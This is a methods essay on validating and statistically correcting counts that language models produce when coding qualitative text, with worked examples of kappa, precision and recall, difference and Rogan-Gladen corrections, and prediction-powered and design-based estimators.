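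Examples used to write the codebook and improve the prompt should stay out of the final test. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score interviews with 72 mathematics teachers on four themes. They set aside 12 interviews for developing the prompt and tested it on the other 60. On the five interviews used to try out prompts, the chosen prompt passed their threshold, a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. On the 60 new interviews it reached only 0.49, though asking the model to reason in four set steps raised that to 0.60. The drop may be partly chance, since five interviews provide just 20 scores. But a prompt adjusted to work on certain interviews will tend to do worse on others.

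### A worked example with 200 passages

Suppose the two coders have settled their disagreements on 200 passages, and the comparison with the model gives this table:

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Model: no | 8 | 132 | 140 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The model and the people agree on 48 + 132 = 180 passages, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most passages don't mention cost and both mostly answer "no". Cohen's kappa subtracts the chance agreement:

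κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The model marks 30% of passages "yes" and the people mark 28%. If both distributed their answers at random, they would both answer "yes" on 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of passages and both answer "no" on 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4%. So p_e is 0.588, and

κ = (0.900 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.312 / 0.412 ≈ 0.76

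Precision and recall measure false items and omissions separately. Of the model's 60 items, 48 are correct, so precision is 48/60 = 80%. The model found 48 of the 56 true items, so recall is 48/56 ≈ 86%.

The model's codes differ from the manual codes on 20 passages, with 12 false inclusions and 8 omissions. Because the omissions cancel most of the false inclusions, the model's total of 60 is only 7% too high compared with the manual count of 56. One in five passages on the model's list doesn't belong there, which matters to anyone who quotes from it.

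By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. The 0.76 here is therefore substantial, but kappa doesn't measure how accurate a count is. If the model had found all 56 true items and wrongly added 20 others, it would still have disagreed with the people on 20 passages, and kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.78. But the total would have been 76, which is 36% too high. A team that wants a count should look at missed items and wrong additions separately.

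Plain agreement is a worse guide when items are rare. If only 10 of the 200 passages contained complaints about cost, a model that answered "no" every time would agree with the human coders on 95% of them, but its kappa and recall would both be zero. On one theme in Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 93% of interviews, but kappa was only 0.20, presumably because nearly all the interviews had the same score.

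All these measures are also uncertain in a small sample. With 56 true items, a recall of 86% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 93%.

### Recounting everything or taking a sample

People should recount everything when the collection is small or when the exact total matters, as in a systematic review. A 60-page report or a folder of 30 short papers takes a day or two to read. A full recount also makes sense when items are rare, because a sample may contain none of them.

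With thousands of reviews or survey answers, a team can realistically check only a sample by hand. It needs two random samples, one from the passages the model accepted and one from those it rejected. The first lets the team estimate how many accepted passages were counted wrongly, and only the second can reveal passages the model missed.

The sample of rejected passages usually has to be larger than people expect. In the example, 8 of the 140 rejected passages are true items. Someone who reads 35 of the 140 at random will find two true items on average, but has a 9% chance of finding none. The problem is greater in larger collections. If a reader checks a random 100 of 5,000 rejected passages and finds no true items, the model could still have missed about 150, or 3% of the rejected passages. That percentage is an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated by dividing 3 by the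 number of passages read. With further calculation, the same samples can also help adjust the total.

Reviewers can also check the places where the model is weakest. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends this for Quicker, an AI tool that helps draft medical guidelines. Quicker extracted numbers with a precision of only about 72%, so reviewers would verify the main results of the most influential trials and a sample of borderline studies. This finds more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but the error rate among the hardest cases is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the collection. A team can add a small random sample to estimate the overall rate.

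### Interviews and mentions

*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the unit of counting matters when checking a model's counts. QualAnalyzer is a free browser extension that sends each row of a spreadsheet to a model separately and saves the prompt and the answer beside it. The team used it to have GPT-5.2 recode published interviews about the reuse of research data. For each interview, the model had to mark whether a topic was present, count the mentions and quote the supporting passages.

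The original codebook gave only labels for many of its topics, so the team had to look up definitions in the original researcher's dissertation. They kept three topics with clear enough definitions:

| Topic | Interviews (model) | Interviews (codebook) | Mentions (model) | Mentions (codebook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics board review | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
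| Consent | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The interview counts match closely, but the model found 30% to 73% more mentions than the original researcher. Lu and colleagues do not establish why. The researcher may have marked a long exchange as one mention where the model split it into several. Someone could check this by reading the saved quotations for the extra mentions and deciding whether each is a new one.

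Even the match on interviews is less convincing than it looks, because the model read 23 transcripts while the codebook's totals cover 30 interviews. If the seven missing interviews resembled the others, the codebook's 22 interviews on ethics review would correspond to about 17 of those 23. The model found 21, so it may have marked the topic as present too often. Comparing the codes interview by interview would show whether it did, but Lu and colleagues compare only the totals.

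They also ran every prompt twice. Both runs found each topic in the same interviews, and their mention counts were identical in 83% to 87% of transcripts and never differed by more than one. The model therefore consistently counted far more mentions than the original researcher did.

Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari (2025) also relied on totals in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers*. GPT-4o and a human researcher each looked for themes in 30 Japanese interviews about "sacred moments" between patients and health workers. Agreement exceeded 80% on common themes such as building relationships, but was about 30% on themes that depended more on culture, such as fate. These percentages compare how often each theme appeared overall. The researcher hadn't recorded which themes were present in each interview, so the team couldn't calculate kappa.

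Comparing frequencies works reasonably well for very common themes. If the model and the researcher each find a theme in 28 of 30 interviews, at least 26 of those interviews must be the same, but if each finds it in 15, they could have picked entirely different interviews. The figure for rare themes is hard to interpret because ChatGPT didn't find "fate" in any interview.

### An audit of sources in analysts' reports

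In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2026), Xue, Zhang and Zhu counted the sources, topics and methods stock analysts used in tens of thousands of reports. They cut each report into segments of fewer than 2,000 characters, had GPT-4o-mini list the items in each segment, and merged the duplicates.

To check the lists, two students went through 198 random segments, which contained 784 sources according to the model. Each student had the model's answer next to the text and noted wrong and missing items. For every segment, Xue and colleagues then took whichever student's count of errors was higher:

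| | Items listed | Wrong | Missing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 784 | 10 | 12 | 2.8% |
| Topics | 670 | 48 | 24 | 10.7% |
| Methods | 126 | 6 | 5 | 8.7% |

An error rate of 2.8% for sources is impressive for a small, cheap model, but it depends on the students having noticed the errors. One student passed 157 segments as fully correct and the other passed 182. Both passed 145, and both rejected only four. They therefore gave the same verdict on 149 segments, or 75%, but given how often each student passed a segment, 74.6% agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.03, so the students hardly agreed on which segments contained errors.

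Xue and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases, such as whether "COVID impact" is a topic about the company or the wider economy. That explains the disagreement over topics better than the disagreement over sources. One student reported 4 wrong or missing sources and the other reported 19. The higher counts from each segment add up to 22, so the students found at most one error in common. With so little overlap, there are probably more errors that neither student found.

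Another of the team's tests also suggests that the model missed more sources than the students reported. When the team cut 200 reports into shorter segments of up to 1,500 characters, the average number of sources per report rose from 19.8 to 24.7. This is a 25% increase, whereas adding the missing sources that the students reported would have raised the count by only 1.5%. Some of the extra sources may be the same ones under different names, and Xue and colleagues suggest that finer splitting explains part of the increase. But they also say that the model tends to miss minor items in longer segments. The students may have missed them too, because they started from the model's list.

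The team mainly wanted to compare reports. A consistent undercount is less of a problem for that than for finding out how many sources a single report uses.

### Near-perfect agreement on survey answers

The best result comes from *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds on climate change* (Lee, Kirkland and colleagues, 2025), a study of 4,857 written survey answers. Two people read 322 of the answers and agreed on five themes, such as "evidence and information" and "trusted sources", plus a category for irrelevant answers. The two people and GPT-4o then separately coded 400 answers.

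GPT-4o agreed with each person on 90% to 99% of answers, depending on the theme, and the two people agreed with each other on 97% to 99%. Lee and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. It was 0.86 to 0.98 between GPT-4o and the people, which counts as almost perfect agreement. The researchers then used the model for all the answers.

The choice of measure raises the agreement score here, because AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa when a theme is rare. About 9% of all the answers mentioned trusted sources, and GPT-4o agreed with one of the coders on 95% of the sample, for an AC1 of 0.94. If GPT-4o and the coder each applied the theme to 9% of the sample, kappa would be only about 0.7. A reader should therefore check which measure each study used before comparing their scores.

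The test also wasn't fully independent, because the people had used 322 of the 400 answers to write the codebook, so its definitions would fit those answers best. GPT-4o did worst on the theme of action by governments, companies and the public. It sometimes counted an answer that praised such action without saying that it would change the writer's mind, which makes the count too high.

### Poor agreement on security comments

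Camporese and colleagues had a harder task. In an unpublished experiment, students had looked for security flaws in computer code and explained their decisions in 263 short comments. Four people had labelled the comments with categories such as "a variable or method name appears" and "describes a possible attack". The researchers asked four models to take over one person's share, using nine of the categories. With the most detailed prompt, the averages were:

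| Model | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 | 74% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 0.30 | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 | 62% | 47% |

GPT-5 missed more than half of the true labels, even though its accuracy was 74%. The models often confused ordinary technical words, such as "debug", with names in the code. With one prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as containing a variable or method name.

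The researchers made the task easier by giving the models other people's labels as examples and, for the final prompt, testing only comments on which the people had agreed. They also excluded Kimi K2 Thinking and other models that returned the wrong number of rows. Adding definitions to the prompt raised average kappa from 0.37 to 0.42, but further examples and explanations made little difference.

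Camporese and colleagues conclude that these models can't reliably replace a human coder. They compare the models with human kappas of 0.93 to 0.98, which is too high a standard because one person in each pair labelled the comments and the other reviewed those labels. Two people labelling independently would probably have agreed less often. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

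Part of the gap between GPT-4o's good result on the survey and GPT-5's bad result here comes from using AC1 in one study and kappa in the other, but the plain agreement figures also differ. Another reason is that the survey themes were broad and the answers addressed them directly, while the security categories depended on fine distinctions in the code that commenters were discussing. A good result on one codebook is therefore weak evidence of how well even a better model will do on another.

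### Errors in the reference standard

People make mistakes too, so when a model and a human coder disagree, the model isn't always wrong. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond human gold standards*, using 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology clinical trials. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it randomised, and a third settled their disagreements. Eight small open-weight models did the same tasks.

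Single reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on abstracts that gave only the number of patients in each group, which they had to add up, than on abstracts that stated the total. Individual models were only 3 to 6 points less accurate. There is much evidence that models add badly, but these sums had only a few terms, and the models had to write an explanation before their answer.

Using two reviewers and an adjudicator removed most of the human errors. This procedure gave the correct total for 99.9% of abstracts that stated it and 97% of those that required a sum. The finding is therefore a good argument against relying on one human coder, but a weak argument against human coding in general.

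Courvoisier and colleagues then rechecked abstracts where at least four models gave the same answer and it differed from the human one. They changed the human answer in 18 of 45 cases on the number of patients, and in 38 of 88 cases on whether the trial tested a drug. All but one of the 38 drug changes went from "drug" to "no drug", so the number of drug trials fell from 447 to 411. The original human labels were 96.3% correct, but the original count of drug trials was 9% too high because nearly all the errors went in the same direction.

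The corrected standard still favours the models somewhat. Nobody rechecked abstracts where people and models agreed, so any errors they shared remained. The person who made the corrections could also read the models' explanations.

In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) found a similar share of human errors. Five models extracted 18 facts, such as sample size and software, from each of 43 psychology papers, and the researchers compared the answers with an earlier team's published data. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 91.3%, and GPT-5 mini the least, at 79.6%. In 65 cases, most of the models contradicted the published data. The researchers rechecked the papers, then corrected the human data in 20 of these cases (31%) and kept it in 42.

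When most of the models disagreed with the human coders, the coders were right about two thirds of the time. Automatically accepting the models' majority would therefore have introduced about twice as many errors as it removed.

In the example of the 200 passages, the team should therefore reread the 20 disputed ones. Suppose that 5 of the 12 passages that only the model accepted turn out to be real complaints, and that the people coded every other passage correctly. The correct total is then 61, which is closer to the model's 60 than to the people's 56. The team should also reread some of the 180 undisputed passages, since the people and the model may have made the same mistake.

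### How the model's answer influences the checker

Showing people the model's labels and asking them to correct the mistakes is quicker, but they may then accept labels they wouldn't have chosen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) attributes this risk to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially a plausible one. The bias would affect both the evaluation of the model and any counts based on the labels.

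The strongest experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

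| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion they were given was wrong. The study used images instead of text, and the suggestions were invented, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for someone checking a list of items. But the conditions are similar, because a checker who finds the first ten entries correct has reason to read the next forty less carefully.

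Among the checks of extracted text, the audit of analysts' reports is the most exposed to this bias, because both students worked from the model's answers. No comparison group read the segments without the model's answers, so the audit can't measure how much those answers influenced the students.

The simplest remedy is to reveal the model's answers only after people have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what short texts reveal about the speaker, did this, and an expert then reviewed the examples on which the people and the model disagreed. The model had correctly identified some examples that the people had missed, such as an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which belonged in the "vegetarian" category. Working in this order keeps the human codes independent while still using the model to find omissions.

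The person who settles the disagreements may still favour one side. A team can reduce this bias by hiding which answer came from the model and mixing in some passages on which the model and the human coder agreed, so that the person can't assume every passage is in dispute.

### What a check costs

Using a model is cheap. Lee and colleagues paid less than one US cent per survey answer, or under $49 for all 4,857, and the coding took a few hours. Simsa and colleagues paid between $0.71 and $10.70 per model to process 43 papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $2.18 and was nearly as accurate as the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6.

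Human reading takes far longer. Reading thirty interviews of 8,000 words each once, at 240 words a minute, takes nearly 17 hours without any coding. Two coders need more than 33 hours between them, plus time for discussion. By then they have the count themselves, so the model has saved them no time, though it may have helped them avoid a few omissions.

A model saves time only if people can leave some of the material unread, for example by reading only the cases where several models disagree. In Courvoisier and colleagues' study, at least four out of five models agreed on the drug question for about 87% of abstracts, and the shared answer was right about 98% of the time. On the number of patients, they agreed for about 90% of abstracts and were right about 99% of the time. People would have had to read only the remaining 10% to 13%. The five models took less than seven hours to process all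 1,020 abstracts. The accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers had used agreement among the same models to decide which human answers to recheck.

Simsa and colleagues also suggest flagging answers for which the model reports low confidence, for example below 0.85. This works better with some models than others. Claude Opus 4.6 reported an average confidence of 0.92 and was right 93% of the time when it gave an answer. GPT-5 mini reported 0.96 and was right 90% of the time, and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They also found that asking the model to quote the text behind every answer made grading faster.

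Time savings also depend on the kind of question. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* cites a study in which 91.0% of the 9,341 facts extracted from 63 papers with AI help were accurate. The citing paper's own results were good for clearly defined facts and worse for facts that needed interpretation. A team can therefore often check sample sizes lightly and spend most of its reading time on themes.

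### Reporting the check

Researchers don't yet have an accepted standard for reporting this work. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a position statement from a methods group at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, describes language models' performance on such tasks as highly variable. COREQ+LLM, a framework that extends a checklist for interview studies to language models, is still under development.

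*A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* (Möllenhoff, Uleberg and colleagues, 2026) already follows the draft framework. The team surveyed 401 ambulance and emergency staff and gave GPT-5 all the written answers to two questions, in one batch per question. The model translated the answers, generated the themes, sorted the answers into them and reported how many fell into each. The paper names the model and the date, includes both prompts, and states that the team left the settings unchanged.

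The paper describes its check just as openly, but the check was weak. One author, who had also written the prompts, reviewed the themes and spot-checked some of the quoted answers. Nobody coded the answers independently, so the paper can't report precision, recall or kappa for its theme counts. The team considered this check proportionate for a small number of answers, but having so few also made them easier to count by hand.

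A useful report would also say how the team chose the passages for checking, how many people coded them, and whether the coders had seen the model's answers. It should include the four numbers in the comparison table, because a kappa of 0.76 alone doesn't show whether the model's total was too high or too low. From 48, 12, 8 and 132, a reader can calculate every measure in the worked example and see that the model overcounted.

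## Correcting a total from a hand-checked sample

A researcher can also use the table of 48, 12, 8 and 132 passages to correct a total that includes passages nobody has read. Suppose the 200 hand-coded passages are a random sample from a collection of 1,000, and the model marked 320 of the 1,000 as complaints about cost. The sample shows how often the model wrongly marks a passage as a complaint and how often it misses one, so the researcher can estimate the true total without reading the other 800 passages.

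### Why high agreement isn't enough

For any collection,

model's total = true total + false inclusions − omissions

If a model agrees with people on 90% of 1,000 passages, it has wrongly counted or missed 100 of them. Its total is off by the difference between the number wrongly counted and the number missed, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100.

Counting a larger collection doesn't remove the bias when one type of error is more common than the other. In the sample, 6% of the passages were false inclusions and 4% were omissions. At those rates, the model's total is on average 20 too high for 1,000 passages and 2,000 too high for 100,000. As the collection grows, random variation shrinks relative to the total, but the average overcount stays at 2% of the passages.

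Rare items make this worse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a case in which 0.1% of posts break a rule. A model finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the posts that don't break the rule. It classifies nearly 99.9% of posts correctly, but its total is 90% too high.

### The difference correction

The rule above also gives the simplest correction. The sample has 8 omissions and 12 false inclusions in 200 passages, which suggests about 40 and 60 in the whole collection:

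320 + 1,000 × (8 − 12)/200 = 320 + 40 − 60 = 300

To find the margin of error, score each hand-coded passage +1 for an omission, −1 for a false inclusion and 0 for agreement. The variance of these scores is about 0.1, because 20 of the 200 are not zero. The 95% interval is then

300 ± 1.96 × 1,000 × √(0.1/200 × 0.8) ≈ 300 ± 39

The 0.8 is the finite-population adjustment. People have already coded a fifth of the collection, so only the other four fifths are uncertain.

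Without the model, the hand-coded sample gives 1,000 × 56/200 = 280, with a margin of ±56. The variance is larger (0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.2) because complaints are more common than disagreements between the model and the hand coding. Hand coding alone would need about 335 passages to reach ±39, so using the model's labels saves coding roughly 135 more passages by hand.

The corrected interval runs from 261 to 339 and includes the model's total of 320. The sample therefore doesn't prove that the model overcounted, although 300 is the better estimate.

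The correction makes no assumption about how the model errs, but it requires that people chose the 200 passages at random from the same collection and coded them correctly. If they instead coded the first 200 passages, and later interviews discuss cost differently, the result can be wrong by any amount. The interval also fails when the sample contains very few disagreements. If people and the model had agreed on all 200 passages, the formula would give ±0, although the model could still have made mistakes in the other 800.

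Correcting the total doesn't correct the list of items, so about a fifth of the model's 320 passages still don't belong there. The total also counts passages, so a team that wants the number of participants has to sample participants and code all of each one's material. Counting distinct names is harder still. Half of a report usually contains more than half of its funders, so doubling the number found there would give too high a total.

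### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published another correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the model's sensitivity (s), or recall, and its specificity (c), the share of non-items it rejects. Here s = 48/56 = 0.857 and c = 132/144 = 0.917.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the two ways in which a model can mark a passage. If θ is the true share of items, the model correctly marks a share sθ of the collection and wrongly marks (1 − c)(1 − θ). Together these make up p, the share that it marks:

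p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1) = 0.237/0.774 ≈ 0.306

The estimate is therefore about 306 passages, with a margin of roughly ±48.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful when the hand-coded sample comes from a different collection. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the model Zephyr marked 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the true share. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, Zephyr would mark about 28% of a collection in which only 10% were hateful. A difference correction calculated from the original tweets would leave the 28% unchanged, because the two kinds of error cancelled out in those tweets. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 10%.

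This correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may change if the new tweets are subtler. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used rates from 164 hand-checked pairs to correct a count over 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

The formula is also unstable for weak models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when s + c − 1 is small, since the formula divides by it. Too few hand labels also make the correction unstable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a test of whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, one specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

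If the model marks nothing, the formula can't produce a positive total. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23. With a random hand-coded sample, the difference correction would still work there because it adds the missed defects directly.

Even after a sound correction, a result may be too uncertain to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a Rogan-Gladen correction reduced the difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

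### Comparing the estimates

The model marked 30% of the hand-coded sample but 32% of the collection, so the sample probably contains slightly too few complaints. The methods differ in how much they add to 280 for this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a general formula with an adjustable weight λ, which here becomes

280 + λ × (320 − 300)

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
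|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded sample alone | 0 | 280 | ±56 |
| Weight with the smallest margin | 0.74 | 295 | ±36 |
| Difference correction | 1 | 300 | ±39 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.29 | 306 | ±48 |

The 295 is also easy to calculate without λ. In the sample, 80% of the passages the model accepted were complaints, as were 8 of the 140 it rejected. Applying those shares to the 320 accepted and 680 rejected passages gives 256 + 39 = 295. When the sample is drawn at random from the same collection, this estimate is the best choice of the four, although they differ by much less than their margins of error.

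### Two general methods

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the difference correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a share, their estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the share of the N passages without hand labels that the model f marks. The second is the average excess of the model's answers over the human answers Y on n hand-coded passages. They acknowledge that this is the difference estimator long used in survey sampling. Their standard interval treats both sets as samples from a larger population, so it is wider than necessary for someone who wants only the count in one fixed collection.

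The labelled and unlabelled material must come from the same source, and the team can't reuse hand labels from developing the model or prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give variants of the method that allow for some kinds of difference between the two sets. They used one to count plankton in images from 2014 with hand labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. The corrected interval contained the true count, unlike the uncorrected one.

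Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed design-based supervised learning (DSL), which allows some passages a higher chance of hand coding than others. Each passage gets the value

Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is a prediction of the human answer, R is 1 if a person coded the passage and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the team would select it. For passages without hand coding, the value is just the prediction. In the example π is 0.2, so with the model's labels as predictions, each omission in the sample adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the total and each false inclusion subtracts 5:

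320 + 8 × 5 − 12 × 5 = 300

DSL normally improves the predictions first, by learning from the hand-coded passages how the model's labels relate to human ones. The program divides the passages into groups and predicts the human labels in each group using the others, so that no prediction is tested on the answers that produced it. The method is valid even if the predictions are poor, as long as the team knows every π and none is zero.

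### Tests on labelled text

Egami and colleagues tested how well DSL estimates the share of texts in a category, which is the same problem as estimating a total. They used collections of about 500 texts, labels from a model called Flan-UL2 and 100 hand labels. These are four of their tasks, with errors in percentage points:

| Task | Model accuracy | Bias without correction | Typical error without correction | Hand labels alone | DSL |
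|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On misinformation, the uncorrected 95% interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for DSL. DSL also reduced the typical error by 14% compared with using hand labels alone, about as much as adding 35 hand labels would. On toxicity, where the model did little better than chance, DSL saved almost no hand labeling.

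The uncorrected estimate was the closest of the three on emotion because the model's bias happened to be smaller than the random error from 100 hand labels. A researcher couldn't have known the bias was that small without hand coding.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two general methods on four datasets, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models. On average, both methods gave better estimates than hand labels alone, and DSL usually came closest to the right answer. But on one dataset DSL did worse than hand labels alone at every sample size, and the team couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable below 200 hand labels. A total probably needs fewer, since the team was estimating five regression coefficients at once.

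In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues asked a model for its confidence in each label, then had people label more of the texts it was likely to get wrong. Their correction, confidence-driven inference, weights each hand-labelled text by 1/π, where π is its probability of being selected, and chooses λ, the weight given to the model's labels, to minimise the error. It reduced the number of hand labels needed by over 25% in studies of politeness, stance and political bias.

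### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Correction also matters when researchers compare counts. Suppose two clinics each have 100 complaints, but the model finds 80 at one and 95 at the other because patients at the first complain less directly. The 15-complaint difference between the model's counts comes entirely from its errors.

Baumann, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a study's conclusion. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the models' labels and once with human labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

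GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two groups, 26% and 36%, to get an overall risk of 31%. The smallest Llama model had a risk of 50%.

Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. Some labels with an F1 score of 93% carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion, and the risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed closely. Researchers could also get the result they wanted by trying several models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%.

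With as few as 100 hand labels, confidence-driven inference reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5%, from 30% to 38% with uncorrected labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than the uncorrected analyses did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 hand labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

Some of those misses are unavoidable, because the human labels that defined the right answer often covered thousands of texts, and an analysis with only 100 labels can't detect the same small differences.

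Dallas Card, a text analysis researcher, raises other doubts in a reply, *Language Model Hacking*. The study treats the human labels as correct, although a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the original coders. About half of the hypotheses compare texts that were split automatically, for example by whether they contain a certain word, and few researchers would choose to test such hypotheses. Card was surprised that DSL did slightly worse than using the same number of hand labels alone, and suspects that a few cases distorted the average. Card still finds the evidence of variation between models and prompts convincing.

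The study's best models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably make fewer errors. Egami and colleagues' results are more direct evidence for a single total, and they show that DSL did at least as well as hand labels alone on the tasks above.

### When the hand labels are wrong

Every correction assumes that the hand labels are right. In the example, one wrong hand label changes the difference correction by 5. If the coders had missed 5 real complaints among the 12 apparent false inclusions, the corrected total would be 325 instead of 300.

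Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, adapted DSL to this problem. Two people code a random sample, and an expert settles some of those passages. The method uses the expert's answers to correct the coders, and the corrected sample to correct the model. In simulations with 50,000 texts, it gave these results for the share of items:

| Difficulty | Typical error, coders' majority | Typical error, with expert | Intervals containing the truth, coders' majority | Intervals containing the truth, with expert |
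|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 points | 0.6 | 82% | 95% |
| Realistic | 1.6 | 1.7 | 57% | 95% |
| Hard | 2.3 | 3.4 | 43% | 94% |

The expert's answers improved the estimate itself only in the easy case. Their main benefit was a realistic margin of error, since ordinary DSL did not account for the coders' mistakes and gave a margin that was far too small. The coders' errors nearly cancelled out in these simulations. If human errors leaned in one direction, the expert's answers would matter more for the total.

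The expert should see most of the disagreements and a random share of the passages on which the coders agreed. Otherwise nobody can detect the mistakes that both coders made. The team must record the chance of selection for each group, as with any other DSL sample.

### Choosing the passages

The safest way to choose a sample is to number every passage and let a program draw numbers at random. How many passages people need to code depends mainly on the margin they want, not on the size of the collection. At the example's error rates, a margin of ±2 percentage points requires hand-coding about 490 passages in a collection of 1,000, but only about 950 in a collection of 100,000, so correction saves far more reading in large collections. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for choosing the sample size in more complicated analyses.

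The team should fix that sample size in advance. If it keeps checking the result and stops as soon as the interval looks good, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops. With labels from three cheap models, including GPT-6-Luna, it estimated the share of misinformation among headlines with an interval 10 percentage points wide, using 616 hand labels compared with 742 for the best alternative. But being able to stop at any time takes many more hand labels, since a team that fixed the number beforehand could get the same width with 380 and no model.

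For rare items, a simple random sample wastes most of the reading. Suppose the model accepts 200 of 10,000 passages. A random sample of 400 would contain only about eight of them. The team can instead sample the accepted and rejected passages separately and weight each result by the number of passages it represents:

| Model's answer | Passages | Hand-coded | True items found | Weight | Estimated items |
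|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| No | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 32.7 | 98 |

The weighted estimate of the total is 258. Without the weights, 83 true items in 400 passages would suggest a total of 2,075. The estimate of 258 is uncertain because it depends heavily on three items the model missed. The 95% interval for missed items alone runs from about 20 to 283, so further reading should go to the rejected passages, especially those the model was unsure about.

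A sample of only accepted passages can't reveal omissions, however large the sample is. DSL can't correct for the rejected passages by weighting, because they had no chance of being selected. In the application in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), for example, correcting the model's omissions removed all of the bias from the result, while correcting its false positives removed none.

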